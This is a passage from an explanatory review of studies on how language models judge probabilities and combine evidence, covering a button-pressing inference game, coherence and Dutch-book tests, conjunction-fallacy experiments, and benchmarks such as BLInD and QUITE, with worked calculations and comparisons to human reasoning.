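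The lack of middling ratings is more informative, because each rating is a measure of uncertainty. But even people never closely agreed that an outcome had a middling likelihood. Where the typical rating was near 50, individual ratings varied widely, but they almost always had a single peak rather than splitting into two opposing groups.

The study links the models' extreme ratings to earlier evidence that language models are overconfident. The models may be overconfident here too, but these ratings can't show it, because nobody knows how often such outcomes occur. Suppose people give an outcome an average rating of 60 and a model gives it 90. The model's rating would be more accurate than people's if the outcome happened 85 per cent of the time, but less accurate if it happened 55 per cent of the time.

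The ratings also don't test coherence. A drought can both kill the crops and contaminate the water, so the two probabilities don't have to add up to any particular total.

The models' chains of thought give limited evidence about how they combine what they know. The researchers read 100 of them, and in 90 the model considered other things that might happen. For instance, one model was asked how likely it was that the owner of a bicycle with a flat tyre pumped air into it. The model noted that the owner might instead replace the tyre, take it to a shop or not fix it at all. Models also generally reasoned for longer about predictions on which people disagreed. They could evidently think of alternatives, but their final ratings still tended to be extreme. They may have given the alternatives too little weight, or they may have correctly judged them unlikely. A chain of thought may also leave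 out some of what determined the answer.

### A game with a best strategy

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* uses a game in which answers can be right or wrong. Each press of one of four buttons produces red or green. One button produces red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. A player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds and then says which one is most likely to produce red. In each round, up to three buttons are unavailable, so players have to try others.

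With these probabilities, integrating the evidence is simple. Each red makes a button 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely to be the special one, relative to the others, and each green makes it 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. In one 15-round game, the results were:

| Button | Red | Green | Weight | Probability of being the special button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1.8³ × 0.2 = 1.17 | 0.44 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 | 0.14 |
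| C | 5 | 2 | 1.8⁵ × 0.2² = 0.76 | 0.29 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 | 0.14 |

C produced the most reds, but A is the best answer because a green is such strong evidence against a button. With little reasoning, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b chose C based only on its two reds. With a long chain of thought, it counted all the results and chose A.

The longer reasoning gave the right answer but used a poor method. The model compared the share of reds, 3/4 for A and 5/7 for C. That method ranks one red from a single press above six reds and one green, although the correct weights are 1.8 and 6.8. This is only one example, but it shows that a model can answer correctly without integrating the evidence properly, and a score based on final answers can't reveal this.

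The human results come from the 46 of 50 competitors who completed all 100 of their games. They won about 61 per cent. Guessing would win 25 per cent, and a player who always made the best possible choices would win 68 per cent. To divide the shortfall from 68 per cent into two parts, the researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have won with the evidence a player had collected. The gap between that rate and 68 per cent is the loss from *sampling*, or choosing poor buttons to press. The rest is the loss from *inference*, or drawing the wrong conclusion from the results.

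| Player | Games won (per cent) | Points lost to sampling | Points lost to inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61 | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, extended reasoning | 63 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 60 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| GLM-4.5, extended reasoning | 54 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5, little reasoning | 45 | 7.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, one-letter answers | about 31 | 8.9 | about 28 |

Of the eight models tested with extended reasoning, six were clearly better than people at inference, and the other two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5, were about as good. All eight were worse than people at sampling, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap could be due to chance. These strengths and weaknesses roughly balanced out, so the best models won about as often as people did, and GPT-5 mini's two-point lead could also be due to chance.

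Extended reasoning cut the loss from inference by 10.9 points on average, but the loss from sampling by only 3.0. The best strategy is to press whichever available button is most likely to be the special one, and people followed it more closely than the models did. Apparently, the models could work out the most likely button when asked at the end, but used that knowledge less when choosing what to press next. Choosing what evidence to collect and integrating it are separate tasks, but a reasoner with one consistent picture of the game should use it for both.

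The comparison favors the models in one way, because the competition lasted only an hour and people had about 36 seconds for each game. The models had a written record of every press, and when gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length, it typically wrote between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before its final answer. People might well have drawn better conclusions with a pen and more time.

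### Forgetful and stubborn players

The researchers also estimated how heavily each player weighted old and new evidence. In their model of a forgetful player, evidence from k rounds ago has a weight of

exp(−β × k)

where a larger β means faster forgetting. With β = 0.5, evidence from four rounds ago counts only about 14 per cent as much as the latest result. A stubborn player has a negative β and gives most weight to the earliest results. At β = 0, every result counts equally, as it should in this game.

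The best players had values close to zero, while weaker models were often strongly forgetful or stubborn. Extended reasoning usually moved a model towards equal weighting and made its final choice follow the evidence more closely. Llama-3.1-70B seemed to lack these same kinds of skill when it let one upset outweigh several wins. Even Centaur did little better than guessing, so learning to imitate people's choices in many other experiments hadn't taught it to combine evidence in this game.

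The researchers recorded gpt-oss-20b's internal activity as it played, to see whether anything inside the model kept track of the evidence. They could predict its choice of button well from this activity. In one game, the evidence first favoured C and then A. With extended reasoning, the activity moved from a pattern typical of choosing C to one typical of choosing A, but with little reasoning it stayed close to the pattern for C.

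This is weak support for the idea that a network can integrate evidence without an outside program. The recordings come from the last few tokens of each chain of thought, when the model may already have written down its choice, so they could reflect that choice rather than the process that led to it.

### Why these results differ from the sports stories

Recent models beat people at inference in the button game, while Llama-3.1-70B did worse than people in the sports stories. The age of the models explains part of this difference. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro failed to explain away in collider problems that most newer models handle well. Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of the model that Wong and colleagues used, scored barely above chance in the button game, although the rules included every probability it needed. It had to answer with a single letter, and might have done better with a chain of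 thought. Still, its poor score suggests that models of this kind have trouble combining evidence even when they are given the causal graph.

Newer models might still struggle when they have to construct the graph themselves. The button game specifies what can happen and how often, and the collider problems specify which variable causes which. A reader of a sports story has to decide whether an energy drink affects effort, by how much and for how long, then keep those assumptions fixed across eight questions. Doing well with a given graph shows that a model can integrate evidence, but not that it can do so while also deciding what belongs in the graph. ProbCOPA leaves that decision to the model, and the reasoning models still differed from people on it. But it has no correct answers or logically related questions, so it can't show whether the models differed because they integrated evidence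 poorly.

The studies also score models differently. The button game counts correct answers, whereas the sports stories measure how closely a model's judgments match people's. These goals conflict in the collider problems, because a model that treats independent causes as independent becomes less like the students. They conflict less in the sports stories, where people's average judgments are close to those of a Bayesian program. A model that learned to weigh every match result properly would probably become more like people there, even if the same improvement made it less like them in a collider problem.

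## Checking a model's probabilities against one another

If a model gives a 70 per cent chance that a factory will close and a 40 per cent chance that it will stay open, at least one answer must be wrong, because the two probabilities have to add up to 1 whatever happens to the factory. Researchers can use rules like this to test a model's answers against each other without needing correct answers or human ones for comparison. This is useful for situations like the sports stories, where no one can say exactly how likely Peyton is to win the next match.

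Agreement among a model's probabilities proves little by itself. A model that answers 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question gives an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 1, and it also passes several subtler checks. A good test needs to combine different consistency rules or also measure accuracy.

### Early tests on weather, politics and forecasts

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2) much the same test that English students had taken about icy and frosty days. Half of the 24 pairs of events were about English weather and half about politics and society, such as Britain leaving the EU and Greece leaving the EU. For each pair, the researchers asked for the probability of each event, of both, of at least one, and of one without the other. Each question was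 a separate prompt, and the models had to reply with only a number.

The models broke the rules in the same pattern as people. One of the rules is

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The left-hand side tended to be above zero, while balanced rules, which add and subtract equal numbers of probabilities, held fairly well. Larger models deviated less than smaller ones from the same developer, but none was fully coherent. When the researchers repeated a question, the answers varied most near the middle of the scale, as people's do. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the pattern comes from learning to predict the next word, and they connect it to the Bayesian sampler.

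A simpler tendency could produce much of this resemblance to people's judgments. As the researchers point out, a model that always answered 0.5 would satisfy the balanced rules and miss the rule above by 0.5. The resemblance therefore doesn't show that models arrive at probabilities the way people do.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used forecasts of real events, so that they could also see whether coherent models were accurate. They applied ten checks. One requires the same probability for two wordings of the same question, and another requires that

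P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B)

The researchers asked each forecaster up to 5,000 sets of related questions, with every question asked separately. A forecaster failed a check if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving a 50 per cent chance to an event and a 60 per cent chance to its opposite.

On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58 per cent of the checks on an event and its opposite, and 56 per cent of the checks on two wordings of the same question. Because rewording a question led to nearly as many failures as reversing it, much of the inconsistency may come from unstable answers rather than bad logic. *Beyond Calibration* mentions another audit that supports this interpretation.

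Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). For the conditional-probability check, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the check on an event and its opposite, it was 0.60 on the forecasting-website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where the less consistent models were, if anything, more accurate. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation.

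The researchers then adjusted one model's forecasts to satisfy a single consistency check. This made the forecasts more consistent on that check, but it didn't reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate. A model can evidently pass one check without having a consistent picture of the situation.

### Inferring something nobody has observed

Potash's test from October 2026 is closer to the sports stories, because the model has to infer a latent variable. It uses the law of total probability, which for a yes-or-no latent variable Z is

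P(X) = P(Z) × P(X | Z) + P(not Z) × P(X | not Z)

In the textile-plant problem, X is the plant's closure and Z is whether a newspaper is careful. Potash asks for P(X) directly, asks for each probability on the right-hand side in a separate session, and compares the direct answer with the value calculated from the right-hand side.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that the newspaper is careful, 0.8 that the plant will close if it is, and 0.3 that the plant will close if it isn't. These answers imply

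0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

Asked directly, the model says 0.70. Potash measures the gap between them in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and calls it the *residual*:

ln(0.70 / 0.30) − ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44

On this scale, a change from 1 to 2 per cent is as large as a change from 33 to 50 per cent.

There are four types of problem:

- **Sources:** Several sources with known track records report on an event. The model has to infer whether one of them is careful.
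- **Fault diagnosis:** An inspection log describes a machine's symptoms. The model has to infer which of three faults it has.
- **Linked claims:** Sources of varying reliability report on several statements, and the model judges whether all of them are true.
- **Tables of counts:** The model works out what would happen if someone imposed a treatment, such as charging a battery slowly.

The linked claims are the most complicated. In one example, the claim is that a publisher has its headquarters in a certain building and publishes a certain author, who writes about the Cold War and other subjects. The names are invented, so a model can't answer from memory. In the correct solution, the statement linking the publisher to the author has a probability of 0.487. The whole claim has a probability of 0.939 if that statement is true and 0 if it is false, so its overall probability is about 0.46.

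The first three types come in two versions, one that gives every probability as a number and one that uses words such as "usually". Seven models answered the same questions:

| Model | Reasoning setting | Average size of residual | Persistent residual | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | medium | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
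| DeepSeek V4-Pro | high | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | low | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | high | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | medium | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its implied ones by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The gap between these two models could be due to chance, but both were clearly more coherent than Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

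### Unstable answers and inconsistent judgments

A model can have a large residual just because its answers change with the wording. To separate this from real inconsistency, Potash asked some of the questions in three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that".

Suppose the three residuals for one problem are +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1. They average zero, so asking several times and averaging the answers would remove the inconsistency. If they are +0.4, +0.5 and +0.3, averaging still leaves +0.4, because the direct answer is too high relative to the others every time. The *persistent residual* in the table is the typical size of this average, corrected for the noise that remains after averaging only three wordings.

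GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average residual and similar amounts of noise, but Gemini's persistent residual was much larger. Much of Gemini's inconsistency persisted after rewording, while GLM's was mostly instability. Persistent residuals are better evidence of faulty integration. They were clearly above zero for Gemini, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Haiku and GPT-6.1 Sol, though GPT-6.1 Sol's was small.

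Most of this inconsistency varied from problem to problem, so no fixed correction would remove it. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its implied ones, and Gemini's tended to be lower. On the linked claims, Haiku overrated a combination of statements relative to its parts, which resembles the conjunction fallacy, but Gemini underrated it.

These results don't show whether newer models still move their answers towards 0.5, because this general caution almost cancels out in the test. If the reasoner in the example had judged consistently but moved every answer a fifth of the way towards 0.5, the direct answer would be 0.58 and the implied one 0.572. The test is still sensitive to errors in combining particular pieces of evidence.

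### Where the answers stop agreeing

Every model was almost perfectly consistent on source and fault-diagnosis problems that included all the numbers, with average residuals of at most 0.055. Turning words into numbers wasn't the main difficulty either, since six of the seven models had average residuals between 0.04 and 0.11 on fault diagnosis with verbal descriptions.

The models did worse on the linked claims. With verbal descriptions, the average residual was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Even when the problem stated every number, Haiku's was 0.38, compared with 0.01 for GPT-6.1 Sol. All the evidence was in the prompt, so the models had little to retrieve apart from the meaning of words like "usually". This is close to the weakness Wong and colleagues suspected, but the results for the best two models show that not all language models have it.

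A problem about 300 batteries from two production lines shows a particularly clear failure. Of the batteries that technicians had charged slowly, 67.35 per cent kept most of their capacity. But most of these came from the older line, whose batteries did much better with slow charging. For a battery picked at random from all 300 and then charged slowly, the right calculation is

0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605

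When Potash asked DeepSeek V4-Pro for the four numbers on the left, it gave all of them correctly. When asked for the result directly, it answered 0.6735, which doesn't account for the production lines. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. These were isolated slips, since both models were consistent on the other problems of this type, but they show that a model can give every number in a calculation correctly and still get the result wrong.

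Inconsistent answers were also less accurate. Within each model, direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those with a residual below 0.1. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

The residual doesn't show which answer to trust. When a model's direct and implied answers conflicted, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, while the implied answer was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek. Breaking a question into parts would therefore help some models and hurt others.

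### Longer reasoning did not bring more agreement

The two most coherent models reasoned the least, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, which wrote more than 30 times as much as either, came third. Comparing different developers' models can be misleading, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each repeated question. Answers to the wording that prompted longer reasoning were not reliably more or less consistent for any of the seven models.

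This is consistent with the button game, where models became much better at inference when they went from little reasoning to a lot, because Potash compared longer and shorter reasoning at a single setting. Models may need some reasoning but benefit little from more.

The models also ran on different settings. GLM and DeepSeek ran on high because they have no medium setting, and Grok ran on low to save money. The persistent residuals are imprecise because they come from only 83 comparisons. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's estimate is 0.00, but the true figure could be as high as 0.14. No people took the test, so it doesn't show whether any of these models is more or less coherent than a person.

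### Betting against a model's answers

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that is certain to profit from someone's inconsistent probabilities, like the bookmaker's bets on the two rowers. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no one can make a Dutch book against it. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) turned this result into a measure of incoherence. A computer searches for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit, which simultaneously tests every rule that applies to a set of questions.

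They showed models a stock's daily returns over the past 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return, z, measured in standard deviations. There were four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. These can be combined into 14 different events. In one particularly incoherent case, the probabilities included

P(−1 ≤ z < 0) = 0.4000

P(0 ≤ z < 1) = 0.3833

P(−1 ≤ z < 1) = 0.8167

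The two narrow ranges together make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to 0.7833, while the wide range's probability is about 0.82. If a ticket on each range pays £1 when the return falls in that range, a bettor can buy tickets on the two narrow ranges for about 78 pence and sell a ticket on the wide range for about 82 pence. If the return falls in either narrow range, the bettor collects £1 and pays out £1. Otherwise, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps about 3.3 pence either way, or 1.1 pence for each of the three tickets.

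Andrews and Sarkar's measure is this profit per unit staked, which is 0.0111 here. It is also the smallest adjustment that would make the answers coherent, with both narrow probabilities raised by 0.0111 and the wide one lowered by the same amount.

The researchers tested 15 models on 100 *stock-days* (one stock on one date), asking each question in a separate session. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's answers coherent would require changing some of them by about 20 percentage points. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

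GPT-OSS-120B dates from August 2025, but it was more coherent than newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Greater overall ability evidently doesn't guarantee coherence. The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B for the rest of their experiments, so the following results come from a model that was already unusually coherent.

### Linked events and irrelevant remarks

Incoherence rose when the questions also covered combinations of events, such as stock A falling sharply on the day stock B rises. Part of this rise was inevitable, since extra questions give a bettor more to bet on and can never lower the maximum profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the events were linked. Closer links raised the average profit by about 0.001 for events involving two stocks and 0.002 for events on two days. The 0.002 increase is about as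 large as the model's entire incoherence on the basic questions.

Irrelevant remarks had a stronger effect. The researchers added notes from the person asking, such as a mention of having had coffee or of a phone battery being at 70 per cent. Most of these notes made the forecasts less coherent, and the worst raised incoherence about tenfold. Two of the most harmful were a remark about feeling optimistic and an admittedly uninformed hunch that the probability was around 70 per cent.

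A hunch like this could easily cause contradictions, because it accompanied every question. If it increases the model's probability of a rise from 0.5 to 0.55 in one session, and its probability of a fall by the same amount in another, the two add up to 1.1 instead of 1.

Some relevant information also raised incoherence, including the company's name and a news headline. Telling the model how many past returns fell in each range lowered incoherence, but asking the model to count them itself and then apply its own judgment raised incoherence considerably. Perhaps the model applied that judgment differently to each question.

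Random variation explains little of this model's incoherence. When asked the basic questions five times, the model gave the same answer every time to 95 per cent of them, and averaging the five answers to each question improved coherence only modestly.

### Asking all the questions at once

When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt, the incoherence shrank to about the size of rounding errors. Asking about an event together with its opposite also helped. But asking about two less closely related events together made the answers less coherent, so putting questions in the same prompt isn't enough. The model seems to benefit from seeing questions whose answers constrain each other.

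A likely explanation is that a model shown the whole list can choose one probability for each of the four ranges and get the rest by addition. If it chooses 0.15, 0.36, 0.34 and 0.15, the probability of a return between −1 and 1 has to be 0.70. Those four numbers are a very simple local world model. In separate sessions, the model has to choose them again for every question, with no record of what it chose before.

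A model that gives incoherent probabilities across sessions may therefore still be able to combine what it knows into a consistent picture, but have no way to carry that picture from one session to the next. So far, this result covers only one model and one kind of question, in which the links between events are obvious from the wording.

Jhang (2026) found a similar effect in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, using problems like the one about Linda. One is about Tomasz, who spends nearly every weekend hiking with a camera and a field guide and records every bird species he sees. The two questions are how likely he is to drive a long-haul truck, and how likely he is to drive one and belong to a birdwatching club.

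The table shows the probability that both statements are true minus the probability of the less likely one, in percentage points, averaged over 20 descriptions. A positive figure means the model committed the conjunction fallacy on average.

| Model | Asked separately | Asked together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | +0.1 | −3.3 |
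| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −1.1 | −4.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +9.6 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.0 | −2.8 |

Every model rated the combination as less probable, relative to its less likely part, when it answered both questions in one reply. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-8B went from a clear conjunction fallacy to none on average. A model that rates the combination below that part on average can still rate it too high for some people.

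GPT-OSS-120B did badly on the separate questions here, although it was the most coherent model on stock returns. The stock prompts all contained the same 60 numbers, so the model started from the same data in every session. There is nothing to count in Tomasz's hobbies, so the model has to make a new judgment each time.

### Agreement without better answers

Asking questions together doesn't necessarily make the answers more accurate. In another experiment, Jhang gave four smaller models problems with three options, exactly one of which was true, and then rescaled their probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. The average error was 7.0 percentage points when the models judged each option in a separate session, 7.4 when they judged all three together, and 8.7 when they were also told to make the total 100. The difference between 7.0 and 7.4 could be due to chance, but the instruction seems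 to have made the answers slightly less accurate.

The form of a question can also guarantee coherence without any reasoning. *Beyond Calibration* examined a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer. When the researchers asked separate yes-or-no questions about three outcomes that covered every possibility, the probabilities added up to about 1.14 on average, instead of 1. A single multiple-choice question can't produce this error because the model divides a total probability of 1 among the options, so even random answers would add up correctly.

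Another possible remedy is to ask a model for several estimates of the same probability. If people's judgments are incoherent because they imagine too few cases, a model might do better by considering more. Jhang asked models for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates of the probability that Tomasz is both a truck driver and a club member ranged from 0.5 to 5 per cent. Their weighted average was 1.925 per cent, compared with 2 per cent when the model answered directly.

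Across the 20 descriptions, asking for several estimates produced no clear change in the conjunction results for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. On problems with a correct Bayesian answer, it made four smaller models less accurate:

| What the model had to give | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One answer | 5.1 |
| A short calculation, then an answer | 0.8 |
| Several estimates | 7.8 |
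| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 |

The request for weights must have led the models to produce worse estimates, because ignoring the weights and taking a simple average of the same estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points. The estimates also weren't independent, because the model wrote each one after seeing the previous ones. Writing out the calculation, which is a way of integrating the evidence, worked much better than collecting more guesses. On problems that described the same facts in positive or negative terms, weighted estimates did reduce the error, from 7.9 points to 2.1, but most of the improvement came from one model.

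### Which comparison with people is fair?

In the sports study, both the people and the language model answered all eight questions about a story in a single session. In the main tests in this section, the model answered each question in a new session, with no memory of the others. A person tested this way would have to read the story, answer one question, forget everything and start again.

An MSA builds a coherent model for each situation, but it could still look incoherent on Potash's test if it received one question per session. It can write a different program each time it is given the same story. One program might give athletes a 5 per cent chance of injury and another 10 per cent, so their answers needn't agree.

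Asking questions in separate sessions tests whether a model's views depend on which question it is asked. Andrews and Sarkar chose this format because it matters in practice, since different users often ask related questions in separate conversations. But the claim about integration concerns whether a reasoner can form one consistent picture of a situation while thinking about it, and asking the questions together is a fairer test of that.

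This check can also be too easy to pass. When "truck driver" appears beside "truck driver and club member", a model can follow the rule without thinking about Tomasz. People also make fewer mistakes when a question makes the relationship between two groups obvious. A model might also give a poor first answer and then make its other answers fit it, as Llama-3.1-70B may have done in the canoe story.

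A better test would ask all the questions in one session but link them through something the reasoner has to infer. The sports questions do this, since the reasoner has to infer that Avery and Blake should receive the same strength rating. Potash's questions would work too if people and models answered them all in one session, in varying orders. Comparing the answers with the correct ones would show whether a reasoner had just made its later answers fit wrong early ones.

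GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly consistent even in separate sessions, a harder test than people faced in the sports study. When a problem has a definite solution, the models may not need a shared picture, because correct answers agree with each other. When a model has to supply some of the assumptions, it also has to make the same ones every time to stay consistent. This may be why GPT-6.1 Sol's average residual on the linked claims rose from 0.01 with exact numbers to 0.16 with verbal descriptions.

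## Experiments that separate knowing the facts from combining them

A model could get one of Potash's verbal problems wrong because it chose a poor number for a word like "usually" or because it calculated badly with that number. Other researchers have tested the two steps separately, either by asking models for facts that needed little combining or by supplying every number so that models had nothing to recall.

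### How well models know real-world rates

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know how common things are among different groups of Americans. The correct figures came from ten large US datasets on subjects such as income, health, drug use, political views and arrests. In 75 tasks, the model had to estimate how one thing varies with another, such as marijuana use with age. In another 94, it had to estimate a yes-or-no outcome from two to five characteristics, such as diabetes from age, sex, race, education and income.

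The researchers asked the network for probabilities in two ways. The first was a question about an individual, such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", with A for yes and B for no. If the network gives "A" a probability of 0.01 and "B" 0.03, with the rest on other words, its estimate of the probability that the person has used marijuana is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 25 per cent. The second asked for the probability itself and offered 22 options from 0 to 100 per cent.

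The score compares the model's average error with that of an uninformed guess:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / uninformed guess's error)

A negative result counts as zero. On the harder tasks, the uninformed guess is either 50 per cent for everyone or the more common outcome for everyone, whichever is closer to the truth. Suppose that 10 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another, equally large group have diabetes. Saying that nobody has it is off by 20 points on average, so an error of 20 points scores zero:

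| Estimates for the two groups (per cent) | Average error (points) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 and 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 and 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 15 and 35 | 5 | 75 |

The best open models averaged 22 on the easier tasks and 17 on the harder ones when they answered questions about individuals. These averages were 41 and 33 when the models chose a probability. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini beat the open models on a selection of 63 harder tasks, but they still scored below 46, which is what someone would get by giving the national rate for every group, as in the third row of the table. GPT-4.1 had scored zero on 11 tasks, most of them about marijuana use, and it scored zero on all of them again when it searched the web.

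These results count against the idea that models are good at every kind of retrieval. But the test measures knowledge of exact rates, and a model can know a lot about diabetes and still fail it. For example, the estimates in the second row get the difference between the groups exactly right but score zero. The harder tasks may also involve some integration, because few texts state the diabetes rate for people of a particular age, sex, race, education and income, so a model has to combine what it knows about each trait.

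The form of the question also affected scores. In an earlier version of the report, Plečko and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B, a model closely related to the one in the sports study. On the harder tasks, it scored 7 when it answered questions about individuals and 27 when it chose a probability. Some of its apparent ignorance therefore came from how it had to answer. No people took the test, and they might not have done better.

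Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*. They used 80 published *Bayesian networks*, which are graphs of variables with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for each combination of its direct causes' values. The researchers gave models the graphs and asked them to fill in the tables, with questions such as how likely a smoker is to develop lung cancer.

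GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other models without extended reasoning all gave estimates closer to the published tables than equal probabilities were. When the researchers swapped the names of the variables at random, so that a question might ask how lung cancer affects construction time, the estimates were hardly better than random numbers, so the models had evidently been using what they knew about each subject.

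That knowledge was worth a fair amount of data. The researchers treated a model's estimate, q, as if it came from α imaginary cases, and added n real cases, of which c had the outcome:

combined estimate = (α × q + c) / (α + n)

With α = 10, an estimate of 0.2 and one positive case out of three give 3/13, or about 0.23, whereas the three cases alone would give 0.33. Combining GPT-4o's estimates with three real cases came closer to the published tables than using 30 real cases alone.

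Reasoning at length didn't improve these estimates. Models did about as well when they gave only a number, and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. But extended reasoning greatly improved inference in the button game. This may be because reasoning can help a model combine evidence but can't give it a rate that it never learned.

Doing better than equal probabilities is a weak test, and the models may have seen some of these networks in training. Both studies also named the relevant variables in the question, so they provide little evidence about the retrieval that matters most in a new situation, which is thinking of a variable that nobody has mentioned, such as a rower's effort.

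### Calculating with every number supplied

Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models*, went to the opposite extreme with a dataset called BLInD. Its problems are about events that have colours for names, so knowledge of the world is no use. In one, the green event has a 40 per cent chance of being true. The pink event has a 22 per cent chance if green is true and an 87 per cent chance if it is false. The overall chance of pink is

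0.4 × 0.22 + 0.6 × 0.87 = 0.61

The problems have between two and ten events, and answering each question requires all of them. The researchers also asked models to list the numbers in a problem and to say which events depend on which. GPT-4 did both correctly on all 900 test problems. But when it used a chain of thought to answer the question, it came within one percentage point of the right answer only 24 per cent of the time, or 29 per cent if it first saw worked examples. Without examples, its accuracy fell from 79 per cent with two events to 10 per cent with five and 6 per cent with ten. It reached 98 per cent when it only had to write the problem out for an outside program to solve.

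GPT-4 had every fact it needed and the connections between them, so its failures on BLInD were failures to combine the facts. They differ somewhat from the failure that Wong and colleagues described. Wrong answers were usually far off because one mistake in a long calculation ruins the result, and most people would also get lost in a ten-event problem without pen and paper. The readers of the sports stories only had to revise their judgments in the right direction and by a sensible amount, without calculating exactly.

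BLInD also leaves out explaining away, because none of its events has more than one direct cause. *QUITE* (Schrader, Lange and colleagues, 2024) includes it. The dataset puts real Bayesian networks on subjects such as medicine, car insurance and severe weather into ordinary English, with three kinds of question. *Causal* questions go from a cause to its effect, *evidential* questions go from an effect back to its cause, and *explaining-away* questions are about one cause when the effect and another cause are known.

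Suppose 30 per cent of drivers are reckless and 20 per cent of days are icy. The chance of an accident is 1 per cent for a careful driver on a dry day, 10 per cent if the driver is reckless or the day is icy but not both, and 15 per cent if both are true.

The causal question is how likely a reckless driver is to have an accident:

P(accident | reckless) = 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.11

The evidential question is how likely it is that a driver who had an accident is reckless. That requires the same calculation for careful drivers, which gives 0.028, and then Bayes' rule:

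P(reckless | accident) = 0.3 × 0.11 / (0.3 × 0.11 + 0.7 × 0.028) = 0.63

If the road was also icy, the ice explains away some of the accident:

P(reckless | accident, ice) = 0.3 × 0.15 / (0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.10) = 0.39

GPT-4 Turbo answered about 37 per cent of QUITE's questions correctly, with or without a prompt that led it through the steps. It could not have relied on background knowledge, since it got only 3 per cent right when the researchers removed the numbers. The marking was so strict that rounding 0.3074 to 0.31 counted as an error. But many answers were far off. GPT-4 Turbo's typical error (the root mean square) was 0.30 when it answered directly, not much better than the 0.36 it would have got by answering 50 per cent every time.

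The language models did best on causal questions and mostly failed the other two kinds. Schrader and colleagues suggest that people write more often about causes leading to effects, so models learn that direction better. Alternatively, backward questions may be harder because they need more calculation. In my small example, the evidential answer requires doing the causal calculation twice and then applying Bayes' rule. If a causal question specifies all of an event's direct causes, the answer may just be one of the percentages in the text. Choosing between these explanations would require comparing forward and backward questions that need equally long calculations. The explaining-away question in my example needs a shorter calculation than the evidential one, so length may not fully explain the results.

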